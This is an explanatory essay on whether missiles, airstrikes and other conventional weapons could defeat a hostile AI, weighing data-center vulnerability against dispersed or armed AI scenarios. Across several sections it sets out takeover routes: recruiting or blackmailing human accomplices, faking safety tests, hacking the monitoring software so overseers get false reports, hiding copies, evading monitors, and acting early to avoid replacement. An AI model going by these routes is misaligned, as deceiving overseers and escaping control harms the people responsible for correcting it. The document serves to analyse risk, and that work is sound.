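# Whether tanks, aircraft and shells would matter in a war against a hostile AI

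## What a war against a hostile AI would involve

A hostile AI is an AI system, or several acting together, that works against human control and would use force, theft or deception to win. People who study the risks of advanced AI have long argued over whether humans could defeat one by force. Part of that argument concerns the conventional weapons armies already own, such as tanks, artillery, aircraft, missiles and armed drones. Conventional weapons destroy by blast, fragments or impact, and exclude nuclear and biological arms.

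No war against a hostile AI has happened, so everything written about one relies on argument, simulation or analogy with wars between people. As of late 2026, AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision) often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They work alone or in large teams and find many security flaws in software, but they still run on machines that people own, power and repair.

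Informed people disagree about how useful these weapons would be, largely because they picture different opponents. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, asked readers to imagine a vast population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization "just by using the Internet". Tanks would not help against such an attack. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College were thinking of wars between states when they called data centers "large, fixed sites that are costly to build" in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. Iran had already hit several by then. An AI that needs such buildings looks much more vulnerable. The same AI could both attack over the internet and depend on data centers.

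The philosopher Simon Goldstein's paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* defines war as any "large-scale, violent, sustained conflict" fought for some goal. The AI side could be one powerful system, many identical ones or an alliance of different ones. Goldstein considers only AI of roughly human-level power, because much weaker systems would pose little risk and strategy would be useless against vastly stronger ones. Whether missiles and shells would matter is an open question only in that middle range, and nobody knows how wide it is. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, Goldstein expects each side to misjudge its chances of winning, and outside analysts have the same difficulty judging them.

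### What an AI runs on

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Training is the long computation that sets the weights. A computer then runs the model by combining them with the text, images or sensor readings it receives. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with access can copy it like any other file.

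The file does nothing by itself. Running it takes chips that perform huge numbers of multiplications at once, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and those chips need electricity and cooling. People in the field call the chips, power and cooling together compute, and a data center is the building or campus that houses it. Vogt and Kollars describe data centers as plain warehouses containing long halls of server racks, powered by the local grid, with industrial generators for blackouts. More than ten thousand data centers operate worldwide, though far from all of them suit heavy AI work. A rack of ordinary processors draws five to fifteen kilowatts, while an AI rack can draw over a hundred. A traditional data center might need twenty megawatts. According to the Modern War Institute article, a single training run could soon need a gigawatt, which is fifty times as much and enough for about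 ten thousand AI racks, not counting cooling.

The buildings would matter, even though the file is small, because compute limits how many copies of the AI can work at once. A rough calculation in Karnofsky's essay assumes that training a system with human-like skills takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the compute used for training could instead run about 300 million copies for a year each. These inputs come from a forecast with very wide error bars. If running a copy takes ten times as much compute, which is that forecast's central estimate, the figure drops to about 30 million. Either way, destroying nine tenths of an AI's compute would leave it able to run only a tenth as many copies, even if the whole file survived.

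The chips come from fabs, plants that build circuits on silicon wafers. Only a handful of fabs make the most advanced AI chips, most of them in Taiwan, and a new one takes years to build. Losing a fab would cut off the supply of chips for replacement and growth, but chips already in place would keep running.

### Shells at the front, missiles at a distance

A tank's gun reaches a few kilometres and a typical howitzer a few tens of kilometres. Armies use them with infantry to kill or drive off the enemy in front of them, and then to take ground and hold it. Gunners often fire at an area instead of a point and make up in quantity what a plain shell lacks in accuracy. All of this presumes an enemy who is somewhere, and Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. (Goldstein's worry there is a different one, that two sides with so little in common would struggle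 to agree on limits to the fighting.)

Precision strike means hitting a chosen point from a distance with a guided weapon. The weapon comes from an aircraft, ship or ground launcher, sometimes more than a thousand kilometres away, and satellite signals or onboard sensors steer it, usually to within a few metres of that point. Planners call the chosen point an aimpoint. A large site has several, since a hit on one hall can leave the next one running. The two kinds of firepower overlap, because aircraft and drones both support troops at the front and strike far behind it.

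### The kill chain

Firing the weapon is a late step in a longer process called the kill chain. The usual American version grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, who predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. Others later added "engage" and "assess", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The six steps are now in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, and in outline they are as follows.

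1. Find: a sensor or an informant picks up something that might be a target.
2. Fix: analysts confirm what it is, locate it closely enough to aim at, and estimate how long it will stay vulnerable.
3. Track: sensors keep it in view. If they lose it, the staff go back to the second step and perhaps to the first.
4. Target: staff choose the effect they want and a weapon to produce it, check the law of war and their own rules, estimate the harm to bystanders, and obtain approval. This can take longer than any other step.
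5. Engage: the order goes out to a crew or operator, who must receive it and understand it before acting.
6. Assess: sensors examine the result, and commanders decide whether to strike again.

*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a fast airstrike that missed its man. At about 2 p.m. on April 7, 2003, someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighborhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater. Hussein survived, and American soldiers captured him that December. *JP 3-60* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2018), the targeting manual for all the American services, warns that a mission can hit the designated target at the designated time and still miss its objective. The gap between hitting the target and achieving the objective could be wider with an AI, because a photograph of a collapsed roof can't show whether another copy is running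 two countries away.

How a target goes through the chain depends on whether it is fixed or fleeting. The U.S. Air Force typically attacks fixed targets with preplanned missions, whose detailed planning starts about three days ahead, and keeps a version that takes minutes for targets that appear without warning. The first three steps are nearly trivial for a known data center, because its location is on record and it doesn't move. Finding the target is most of the problem when it is a copy of the AI hidden on rented servers. Every step also needs working sensors, working networks and people who trust them, and some of the work now relies on AI. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) reports that AI-powered software helped the United States and Israel strike thousands of targets in the opening days of their war with Iran.

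### Exposed, dispersed and armed

How much tanks, aircraft and shells could achieve depends on where the AI is and what it controls. Writers on the subject mostly consider three situations.

An exposed AI still depends on known data centers and on people to run them. Suppose a company's best model runs on three campuses, where technicians replace failed chips and maintain the cooling, and investigators discover that it has been stealing money and faking its safety tests. If the managers cooperate, they can cut the power without any use of force. Force may be needed if the people in charge can't or won't act, for example because the AI has bribed or blackmailed them, or because the campuses are in a country whose government refuses to shut them down. Karnofsky, who is not optimistic about such a war, grants that if the AIs' aims became obvious, humans could "attack or shut down a few concentrated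 areas" and drastically reduce the number of AIs.

A dispersed AI has working copies in many places, some of them hidden or under a government's protection. For example, a dozen small firms in as many countries might each rent servers for what looks like financial trading, with human accomplices signing the leases, while another copy runs in a state that finds it useful and will not give it up. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), addresses an opponent of this kind. Vermeer left out strikes on power and compute because, after what the paper calls a cursory examination, they seemed hard to scale to global reach. That concern about coverage has little bearing on an AI in three known places.

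An armed AI commands robots, weapons or factories of its own. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has described one way an AI could get them, in an interview that Rodriguez summarizes for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Car factories would be converted to build robots, much as factories switched to military goods in past wars, and superintelligent AI in a data center would steer the machines that weld and build. An intermediate step might use unskilled workers, coached by AI over their phones. An AI at that stage could put armed drones around its buildings and produce more of them each week. Tanks would then have machines and territory to attack, and the AI could fire back.

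These do not have to happen in a fixed order. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on AI takeover, described one likely sequence on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He said that by the time an AI is piloting robots to shoot people, it has already been doing a lot of things it was not supposed to do, which is why he emphasizes the cyber attacks that would come earlier. But Karnofsky thinks people may well give AI systems control of drones and military aircraft in the ordinary course of business. An AI that turned hostile after that would be armed from the first day, and it might still be vulnerable because all its copies were in two buildings.

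The situations can also merge quickly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which about fifty people, including current and former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. They first faced a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The researchers wrote that plot, so it is no evidence that events would go that way, but the players' difficulty in responding is more informative. Those who suspected China wanted to prepare for a confrontation with it, but dealing with a rogue AI would require China's help in locking down networks, and they saw no way to do both. People in a real crisis might spend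 the days when an AI was most vulnerable arguing about whether an AI was responsible.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts catastrophic incidents by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". An exposed AI probably belongs in the first class, and one that is both dispersed and armed may belong in the second. This classification is only approximate, since an armed AI whose compute was all in one valley might be beatable, though with terrible losses.

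### What it would mean for weapons to matter

By the most demanding standard, conventional weapons would matter only if force could end the threat and leave no working copy of the AI outside human control. Many people who dismiss these weapons have this standard in mind, and a single surviving copy in the wrong hands could be enough to prevent them from meeting it.

Weapons might also slow the AI by destroying data centers it runs on. It would then run fewer copies and build less for weeks or years, while people repaired their networks and hunted for what was left of it. The value of that delay depends on how well people use it, and on whether they needed those data centers more than the AI did.

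Deterrence works without firing if the AI holds back because it expects to lose more than it would gain. The AI must have something to lose, believe the threat and have some assurance that restraint will leave it better off. Goldstein doubts that such bargains would hold, because AI power may keep growing and both sides would expect the terms to shift.

The war would also involve protecting people and territory. Soldiers who guard a power station or shoot down drones over a city may never affect the AI's compute, but their weapons would still matter to the people who live there.

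The arguments for and against conventional weapons differ on four points. The first is what would survive a missile strike on a data center, and how much of the AI could run elsewhere. The second is how many weapons a campaign would use up and how long the damage would last. The third is whether the weapons would work against an opponent skilled at breaking into computers, and whether leaders would order their use in time. The last is whether tanks and artillery, which seem useless against software, might be useful against an AI with robot forces.

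## The case that conventional weapons would matter little

Most people who doubt that missiles and tanks would help against a hostile AI accept that the weapons would explode where they landed. They doubt that there would be anything worth hitting. No single writer lays out the whole argument, but a strong version, put together from several of them, goes like this:

1. A hostile AI acts through computer networks, and through people whom it persuades, pays, deceives or threatens.
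2. It stays hidden or looks helpful until it expects to win.
3. It has no front line, no army and no capital.
4. Conventional weapons decide wars by destroying an enemy's forces, or by taking or wrecking places the enemy cannot do without.
5. Therefore shells, tanks and bombs would have nothing decisive to hit.

Writers on this side rarely state the fourth premise, but the conclusion depends on it because an AI without a capital city could still have something it cannot do without.

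### An "AI headquarters" on human property

Karnofsky writes in his Cold Takes essay that a company that had trained a human-level AI might be able to run several hundred million copies of it. That would be more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips, and look for ways to run more copies on each chip. Karnofsky assumes only that they have roughly human skills and coordinate against humanity. He sets aside the better-known argument, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that an AI would win by becoming vastly cleverer than people. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

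Karnofsky argues in an appendix that hostile AIs would protect themselves from being unplugged or bombed by first acquiring an "AI headquarters", property they control where they can safely run servers, do research and eventually build robots and weapons. Human allies could get it for them. The AIs would recruit these people through deception, blackmail or a promise of good treatment after the takeover, give them profitable inventions or trading strategies, and have them buy land and rent servers. Alternatively, AIs that found security holes in their own company's systems could fake their activity, so that managers thought a server farm was making money while the AIs used it for themselves. They might also threaten a chief executive or make a deal with a government.

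If a trading firm with human directors legally owns the site and pays its electricity bill, an army has no grounds to attack it and police have little reason to ask for a warrant. Karnofsky thinks that by the time investigators understood what the site was, it might have enough destructive power and human allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

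But a headquarters is a physical place that a missile could destroy, so Karnofsky's AIs do have something like a capital. Secrecy, property law and fear of retaliation protect it for a while, but none of those would stop a warhead once somebody had decided to launch one. Karnofsky also mentions physical protection. The AIs could go underground or split up among several headquarters, and he thinks a huge population of them might fit in a relatively small space.

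That last claim depends heavily on what counts as huge. At the essay's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second for each copy, a chip that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ could run three copies. If it draws 700 watts, roughly in line with the best chips of 2023, ten thousand copies would need about 3,300 chips and 2.3 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial building could accommodate. A million copies would need 230 megawatts, and 300 million would need 70 gigawatts, more than Germany's average electricity consumption. Newer chips and better software would reduce these requirements, perhaps by a lot, but even after a tenfold reduction, 300 million copies would draw seven gigawatts. An AI could probably hide ten thousand copies this way, but hiding 300 million would be much harder.

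Conventional weapons would be less useful in Karnofsky's other scenario. People have kept human-level AI to a small share of the world's chips, but a single AI breaks into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruits a few accomplices and grows from there. Karnofsky borrows Shulman's phrase for such a world, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". This AI would not be at a known campus, so a military planner would not know where to strike. It would also start very small and could do little until it had grown.

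### A takeover that nobody notices

In Shulman's own scenario, which he described to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), the AI takes over the servers it already runs on and needs no secret property. People control an AI with software that adjusts its weights in training, examines its workings or limits what it can do online. An AI that could hack the computers running this software, or that helped write the code, could change the programs meant to restrain it. Managers would keep getting good reports and, because everything seemed to be going well, would give the AI more chips, factories and robots. Rival governments, each afraid that the other would get ahead, might build largely automated armed forces, which would eventually disobey an order.

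An AI would have good reasons to behave like this. Giant server farms are limited in number and outsiders can identify them, so an AI running in one would find it hard to hide. If it passes for a loyal product, people supply it with electricity and repairs.

In Shulman's scenario, however, the AI remains vulnerable to conventional weapons for nearly the whole story. He grants that its servers "could still be physically destroyed" until it either has infrastructure that can survive without people or controls human society. People would have the weapons and know where the servers are, but would have no reason to attack. The scenario shows how an AI might keep people from using their weapons, rather than how it might leave them without a target.

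Shulman also doubts that the deception would be easy. Until the AI has broken its controls, training keeps pushing it towards what human graders rate highly, and they would rate evidence of a plot very highly. If they asked for a plan to suppress a robot rebellion, it would have to write a good one. He called the conspirators' position "astonishingly difficult", and put the chance of a forcible AI takeover, by any route, at one in four or one in five.

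If an AI controlled territory, Shulman sees no hope in guerrilla war. Patel pointed out that the Taliban had outlasted the United States with decades-old rifles. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position, but that law, ethics and reputation limited what they could do to a population. An AI might accept no such limits, and it could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones. Small arms would be of little use by then, but humans would already have lost most of the war.

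### Using people instead of robots

In *Domination*, the lawyer and typographer Matthew Butterick describes the idea that hostile machines would fight with an army as the Skynet fallacy, after the AI in the *Terminator* series. Film-makers choose humanoid soldiers because they look good, but Butterick thinks they make no economic sense for an AI with simpler and cheaper methods. An AI needs somebody to maintain the power grid, for example, and people are plentiful and easy to steer with algorithms, as internet companies have found. Butterick expects such an AI to be "asymptomatic" for a long time and to hand out benefits that weaken resistance. It might be stupid, and it might not want to dominate anyone.

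Artillery is no use against propaganda, so Butterick's point supports the case against conventional weapons. But an AI that relies on people to keep the grid running is in trouble if they stop, or if somebody destroys the part of the grid it uses. Shulman expects a hostile AI to want robots eventually, because with them it could survive without people. Butterick may well be right that it wouldn't start with mechanical soldiers, but it would stay vulnerable if it never built robots of any kind.

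Conventional armies can still matter if an AI works through people. Shulman's historical model is the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which locals with grievances against the Aztecs made up the overwhelming majority of the forces that overthrew them. The Spanish later subjugated their allies too. An AI could similarly get humans to do much of its fighting by offering technology to one government against another. That government would have an army, a border and a capital, so tanks and aircraft on both sides would matter a great deal, though capturing the capital might not capture every copy of the AI.

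Ben Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, goes further than Butterick. He predicts "phantasmal war", in which an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in every relevant field attacks a society's shared sense of what is real with forged media, untraceable cyberattacks and financial collapse. Soldiers would never leave their barracks, so armies would not lose in the field. But he concedes that certain military targets would need a physical attack, and that such AI seems to rely on large server farms "for now". His scenarios, set between 2026 and 2030, are invented. Shulman also takes propaganda seriously, but he told Patel that persuasion is no "magic weapon" and that people put up a lot of resistance to it.

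The defense analyst Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, was pessimistic on more general grounds when Science Focus asked about a war with AI. "I mean, could chimpanzees win a war against humans?" he said, and pointed out that top chess players can no longer compete with machines. If the gap in ability is that wide, the choice of weapon hardly matters. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar mismatch, medieval knights against nuclear weapons, but calls it far from guaranteed. Chess is an unusually fair contest, since both players start with equal forces and neither can cut off the other's electricity. Scharre's comparison fits the vastly stronger AI that Goldstein set aside, but it is less informative about an AI that is roughly as capable as people and runs in buildings they own.

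### What the RAND paper left out

Vermeer's paper, which RAND published in November 2025, examines three ways of countering a catastrophic rogue AI: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools that would hunt the rogue system or use up the computing power it needed. It concludes that none is likely to be reliable. None of the three is a conventional strike, so the paper does not confirm that such strikes would fail, though it could easily be read that way. Vermeer chose these options because they might have worldwide reach and the United States could conceivably carry them out alone and at short notice.

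Vermeer set aside strikes on power or compute as hard to scale globally. They get only a footnote, which also covers high-powered microwave attacks and includes no count of targets, aircraft or missiles.

Vermeer also assumes an opponent that is hard to defeat with strikes. The AI in the paper is dispersed, or about to be, and can survive and function without human maintainers. An exposed AI has neither advantage. Vermeer leaves out local measures too, such as cutting power to data centers, but says the omitted alternatives are probably critical to an overall strategy. Where authorities can identify specific targets and don't need a global effect, Vermeer favors options less destructive than an electromagnetic pulse. The paper lists strikes on key infrastructure as a subject for future research. The footnote is a reasonable choice about what to study, but it is very weak evidence about what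 missile strikes on three known buildings would do.

RAND's role-playing exercise is somewhat better evidence that conventional weapons would matter little. Many players told Smith and colleagues that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread so far. Their priorities, which did not include more missiles, were faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could survive an attack, and a plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down. But those players were responding to an AI that had already dispersed when the second turn began.

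### Which premises fail for an exposed AI

The argument holds up fairly well for a dispersed AI, because planners can't target copies they can't find. It holds up less well for an exposed AI, such as a company's model that runs on three campuses and that its managers can't or won't switch off.

This AI may well act through networks and people, but every message it sends begins as a computation in one of three places. If the chips there were destroyed, the hacking and the bargaining would both stop, although human accomplices might keep following their last instructions for a while. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that there is no single plug to pull, because strong AI systems run across many machines. That is true, but one building can hold many machines, so the number of sites matters much more to a strike planner than the number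 of computers.

The AI also has no front line and no army, as the argument requires, but it cannot do without its three campuses. The argument works only if an enemy with no capital has no such places, which is false for an exposed AI. Shells and tanks would still matter less than missiles and aircraft, unless the campuses lay within range of friendly guns or soldiers had to fight their way in. If the government controlled the ground around the campuses, a few troops could walk in and turn off the power.

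Whether an AI would stay hidden until it expected to win is harder to judge. Even if it did, it might be wrong about its chances. Goldstein uses a standard model from the study of war, in which two sides either agree to divide some resources or fight for all of them, and both lose something by fighting. In an invented example, the resources are worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting. If both sides put the AI's chance of victory at 40 percent, war is worth 30 to the AI and 50 to the humans. That adds up to 80, so some divisions of the 100 would leave both better off than fighting. If each side thinks its own chance is 70 percent, each expects 60 from war, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. At least one side must be badly mistaken, and it could be the AI.

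An AI might also choose to come into the open early. Shulman suggests that some AIs would rather act at once than wait and risk being replaced by a newer model or discovered.

The limited evidence is mixed. Axios describes an incident in which AI agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Those agents did not wait until they could defeat humanity, and OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic's monitoring did less well when the company tested it in ten trials on 40 simulated attacks designed for the purpose. It missed half of the attacks every time and reliably caught only eight. A more capable AI trying to stay hidden could presumably evade monitoring more often than those simulated attacks did.

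Shulman told Patel that an AI is most vulnerable in its earliest phases, when its chips are relatively easy to identify, and that he would therefore expect a takeover to begin in secret. A government would then have its best chance of destroying the AI when it had the least evidence that it should. If the government waited until it was sure, the AI might already have copies on servers that nobody had identified.

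## The case that an AI's buildings are what precision weapons are made to hit

An exposed AI on three known campuses is the kind of target air forces have practised against for decades. Most people who write about attacking data centers have wars between countries in mind, so the argument about a hostile AI has to borrow from them. At its strongest it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI needs a great deal of compute to think and act on the scale that would let it defeat humanity.
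2. Most compute sits in big, fixed sites that outsiders can see.
3. Replacement chips come from a few fabs.
4. The robots that could free an AI from human workers come from factories.
5. Guided weapons can destroy fixed sites at known positions.
6. Therefore the AI's strength rests on targets that armed forces can already reach.

The conclusion concerns the AI's strength rather than its survival. A copy of the weights could outlast every one of these buildings, but it could do only a little with a few chips. The argument therefore depends mostly on its first premise, because even that little might be enough to do serious harm. A few thousand very able copies could perhaps design a pathogen or blackmail a minister. The argument works best against an AI that is about as capable as people and gets its power from the number of its copies.

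### Size, fixed location and integrated systems

The Council on Foreign Relations published Connor Martin's article *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* in October 2026, days after Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Martin writes that data centers are especially vulnerable because they are large, their locations are fixed and their systems are integrated.

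Data centers have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, somewhat more than a soccer field, but the sites that train and run the best AI can be far larger. Initial plans for the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates covered ten square miles, though the project is reportedly under review after Iranian attacks. The Modern War Institute article mentions a proposed campus in rural Utah of 40,000 acres, or about 62 square miles, nearly three times the land area of Manhattan. Air defenses would have a lot of ground to cover at a site that size, and an attacker would need more weapons because there would be more aimpoints.

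Martin contrasts data centers, which can't be moved out of danger, with the B-1 bombers that the United States flew out of Britain that same month. Data centers mostly stand above ground, and the Lowy Institute's *When war reaches cloud AI becomes target* points out that satellite images show their cooling units, generators and turbines. They also need good supplies of power and water, which narrows the search even when the owner keeps an address secret. This holds only for large sites, not for an installation that fits in an ordinary commercial building.

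Karnofsky suggests that AIs could go underground, which would avoid some of this danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no existing defense can protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, but they think burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. The total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground is a hard engineering problem, and enlarging it later would be harder still. A project that takes years and moves that much rock is also difficult to hide.

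A data center's chips depend on the equipment around them. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, disabling cooling systems, transformers or generators can take large computing clusters offline. A weapon can therefore stop the chips without hitting them. Training is especially easy to interrupt, because thousands of chips constantly exchange results and a fault in one part can halt the whole run. Running a finished model is harder to interrupt, because each group of chips can answer requests on its own, even when another group is offline.

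The historian Phillips O'Brien (2026) writes in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* that the Yandex attacks are almost certainly a sign that armies will from now on treat data centers as effective and legitimate strategic targets.

### From the power line to the robot factory

How much an AI would lose depends on which part of its supply chain fails. It needs power and cooling to keep running, and its future capabilities depend on chip fabs and robot factories.

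Data centers worldwide will need about 100 gigawatts more by 2030, roughly doubling their current use, according to the forecast in Vogt and Kollars's article. The article also lists planned campuses of 11 gigawatts in Texas, 9 in Utah and 7.2 in Montana. Together they would use about 27 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the expected worldwide growth, although developers announce more than they build. On the earlier estimate, 300 million copies might need seven gigawatts, so they could all run on one campus of the size planned for Texas.

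If the grid fails, backup generators run until their fuel is gone, and then every copy at the site stops. The chips are unharmed, so the AI gets them back when the electricity returns. How soon that happens depends on heavy equipment that is hard to get. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) observes that each megawatt of data center load needs its own investment in substations, high-voltage lines and cooling, all of which draw on the same constrained materials. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a burned-out transformer can take years to replace. People who hope to use the chips after the war have a good reason to prefer damage to the power supply.

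Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so an AI rack drawing a hundred kilowatts needs about a hundred kilowatts of cooling. Some larger data centers consume up to five million gallons of water a day, though newer methods that bring coolant directly to the chip need less. If the cooling fails, the chips slow down and then switch themselves off, usually within minutes, so the immediate effect on the AI is the same as that of a power cut. Cooling plant is ordinary industrial machinery that many firms can supply, so losing it would probably do less lasting harm than losing a large transformer.

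Hendrycks and colleagues say that most AI compute is concentrated in large data centers. If a strike destroys a campus with 100,000 chips, each running three copies of an AI, the AI loses 300,000 workers at once, and restoring power will not bring them back. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) reports that cleaning soot out of Yandex's supercomputers could take months, but replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years. Russia is an extreme case because it has little access to advanced American chips. A hostile AI with human accomplices and plenty of money might buy replacements more easily, at least until governments started checking who the buyers were.

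The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, and three companies make almost all the fast memory used alongside the chips. Without these suppliers, an AI would slowly lose computing power as its existing chips wore out.

But people own the fabs, and governments could stop the deliveries. Hendrycks and colleagues want a licensing system that would record every high-end AI chip, its buyer and any later transfer. A missile would make sense only if the AI, or a government protecting it, had gained control of a fab. Destroying the fab would also deprive everyone else of chips, so it is hard to imagine leaders choosing this early. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes a smaller dependency, some Chinese-made components in AI data centers, as a chokepoint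 that adversaries could exploit.

**Robot factories** would be the most scattered link, since car plants, which Kokotajlo expects an AI to convert, exist in dozens of countries. No hostile AI has a robot factory yet, so there is no figure for how concentrated its production would be, and losing one would do it no harm today. Losing one later could harm it severely, because it would go on depending on human technicians. The AI might get its first robots by hacking ones that people had already bought, a possibility that Hendrycks and colleagues raise about the humanoid robots several companies are developing. Bombing the factory afterwards wouldn't disable the hacked robots, but it would limit the supply of new ones and spare parts.

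An AI might use biology to avoid needing factories at all. Shulman told Patel about the idea of organisms engineered to do physical tasks under a computer's control, which could multiply without fabs or assembly lines. He prefers to emphasize routes that require less new technology, and this one is less certain to work. If it did, the fourth premise would fail.

### An airstrike before the AI exists

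The best-known proposal to bomb a data center comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In TIME in March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Countries would shut down their large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

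Some readers took this as a call for nuclear attacks. Yudkowsky answered two days later that the strike would use conventional weapons, and that the taboo on using nuclear weapons first still made sense. The nuclear risk came from how the other country might respond. Yudkowsky thought the allies should accept that risk and announce their intentions well in advance, so that nobody built a cluster believing they would back down. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent.

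The comparison with Osirak is apt because Yudkowsky also wants to destroy something unfinished. He thinks the likely result of facing a hostile AI far above human level would be "a total loss", like a ten-year-old playing chess against a top program. He expects such an AI to quickly stop depending on computers, for example by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. So he accepts that an air force can destroy a cluster, but doesn't think this would save anyone once such an AI existed.

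### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a strategy closer to nuclear deterrence. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) Suppose one great power races to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental work. If it succeeds and keeps control, it can dominate its rivals. If it loses control, the AI threatens them too. Either way, the rivals have reason to sabotage the project, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to race. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

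Missiles come late in the plan. The first step is espionage, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a training run or make chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centers and power plants come next. Leaders might consider kinetic attacks, with bombs or missiles, only if those fail, and the paper calls kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary". The steps after that are attacks on many data centers at once and threats against things unrelated to AI. To keep the standoff from turning into a general war, the paper recommends that states tell each other where these thresholds are, put large data centers far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service.

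A careful critique comes from Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which breaks the theory into three claims. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) For simplicity, Delaney makes the United States the leader and China the saboteur:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. Delaney puts this at about 70 percent.
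- Given that, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, at about 60 percent.
- Given both, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war, also at about 60 percent.

Multiplying 0.7 by 0.6 by 0.6 gives roughly 0.25, so Delaney thinks the theory has about a one in four chance of predicting events correctly.

One doubt about the first claim is that even an early superintelligence might be unable to disable all of China's warheads, which would give China less to fear. A doubt about the second is that China may worry about American retaliation or expect to catch up by copying. China would also have no clear moment to act, because the United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time. Delaney's article, which draws on critics at three research organizations and a reply by Hendrycks and Khoja, also gives the counterarguments. Ambiguity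 can still deter, since Russia is cautious even though nobody has said exactly when NATO would shoot down a Russian jet. Small acts of sabotage could also show where China's limits lay before anyone fired a missile.

An objection to the third claim is more relevant to weapons. American companies might carry on in hardened underground sites or spread a training run over many places. The counterargument is that compute is now very centralized, and rearranging it would take time and money while China caught up.

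Most of these doubts are about whether leaders would order a strike and how the other side would respond. Few are about whether a missile would wreck a data center. Delaney's one-in-four chance covers every kind of sabotage, including cyberattacks, so the chance of a campaign of missile strikes must be lower.

RAND's David Frelinger and Karl Mueller start from the same rivalry, but in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) they recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that it can withstand shocks on the way to human-level AI. This might well make a war between states less likely. But if the hostile party were an AI running on the same network, the spare capacity and backup sites could help it survive as well.

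### A rival's project and a hostile AI

Neither proposal is a plan for fighting an AI that has already turned on people. Hendrycks and colleagues are nearly as gloomy as Yudkowsky about that situation, writing that if one powerful AI gets loose "there may be no wrestling back control". Both proposals support the premises that an AI's buildings are visible and breakable, but not the conclusion that breaking them would win the war.

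The first difference is what counts as success. A saboteur wants to stop an unfinished training run, and Delaney counts a six-month delay as enough. A hostile AI has already finished training, or enough of it to be dangerous. Vogt and Kollars estimate that running a model takes about half the power of a training facility, and the work is easier to divide among sites. Six months would still be valuable, but people would have to use the time to find the remaining copies.

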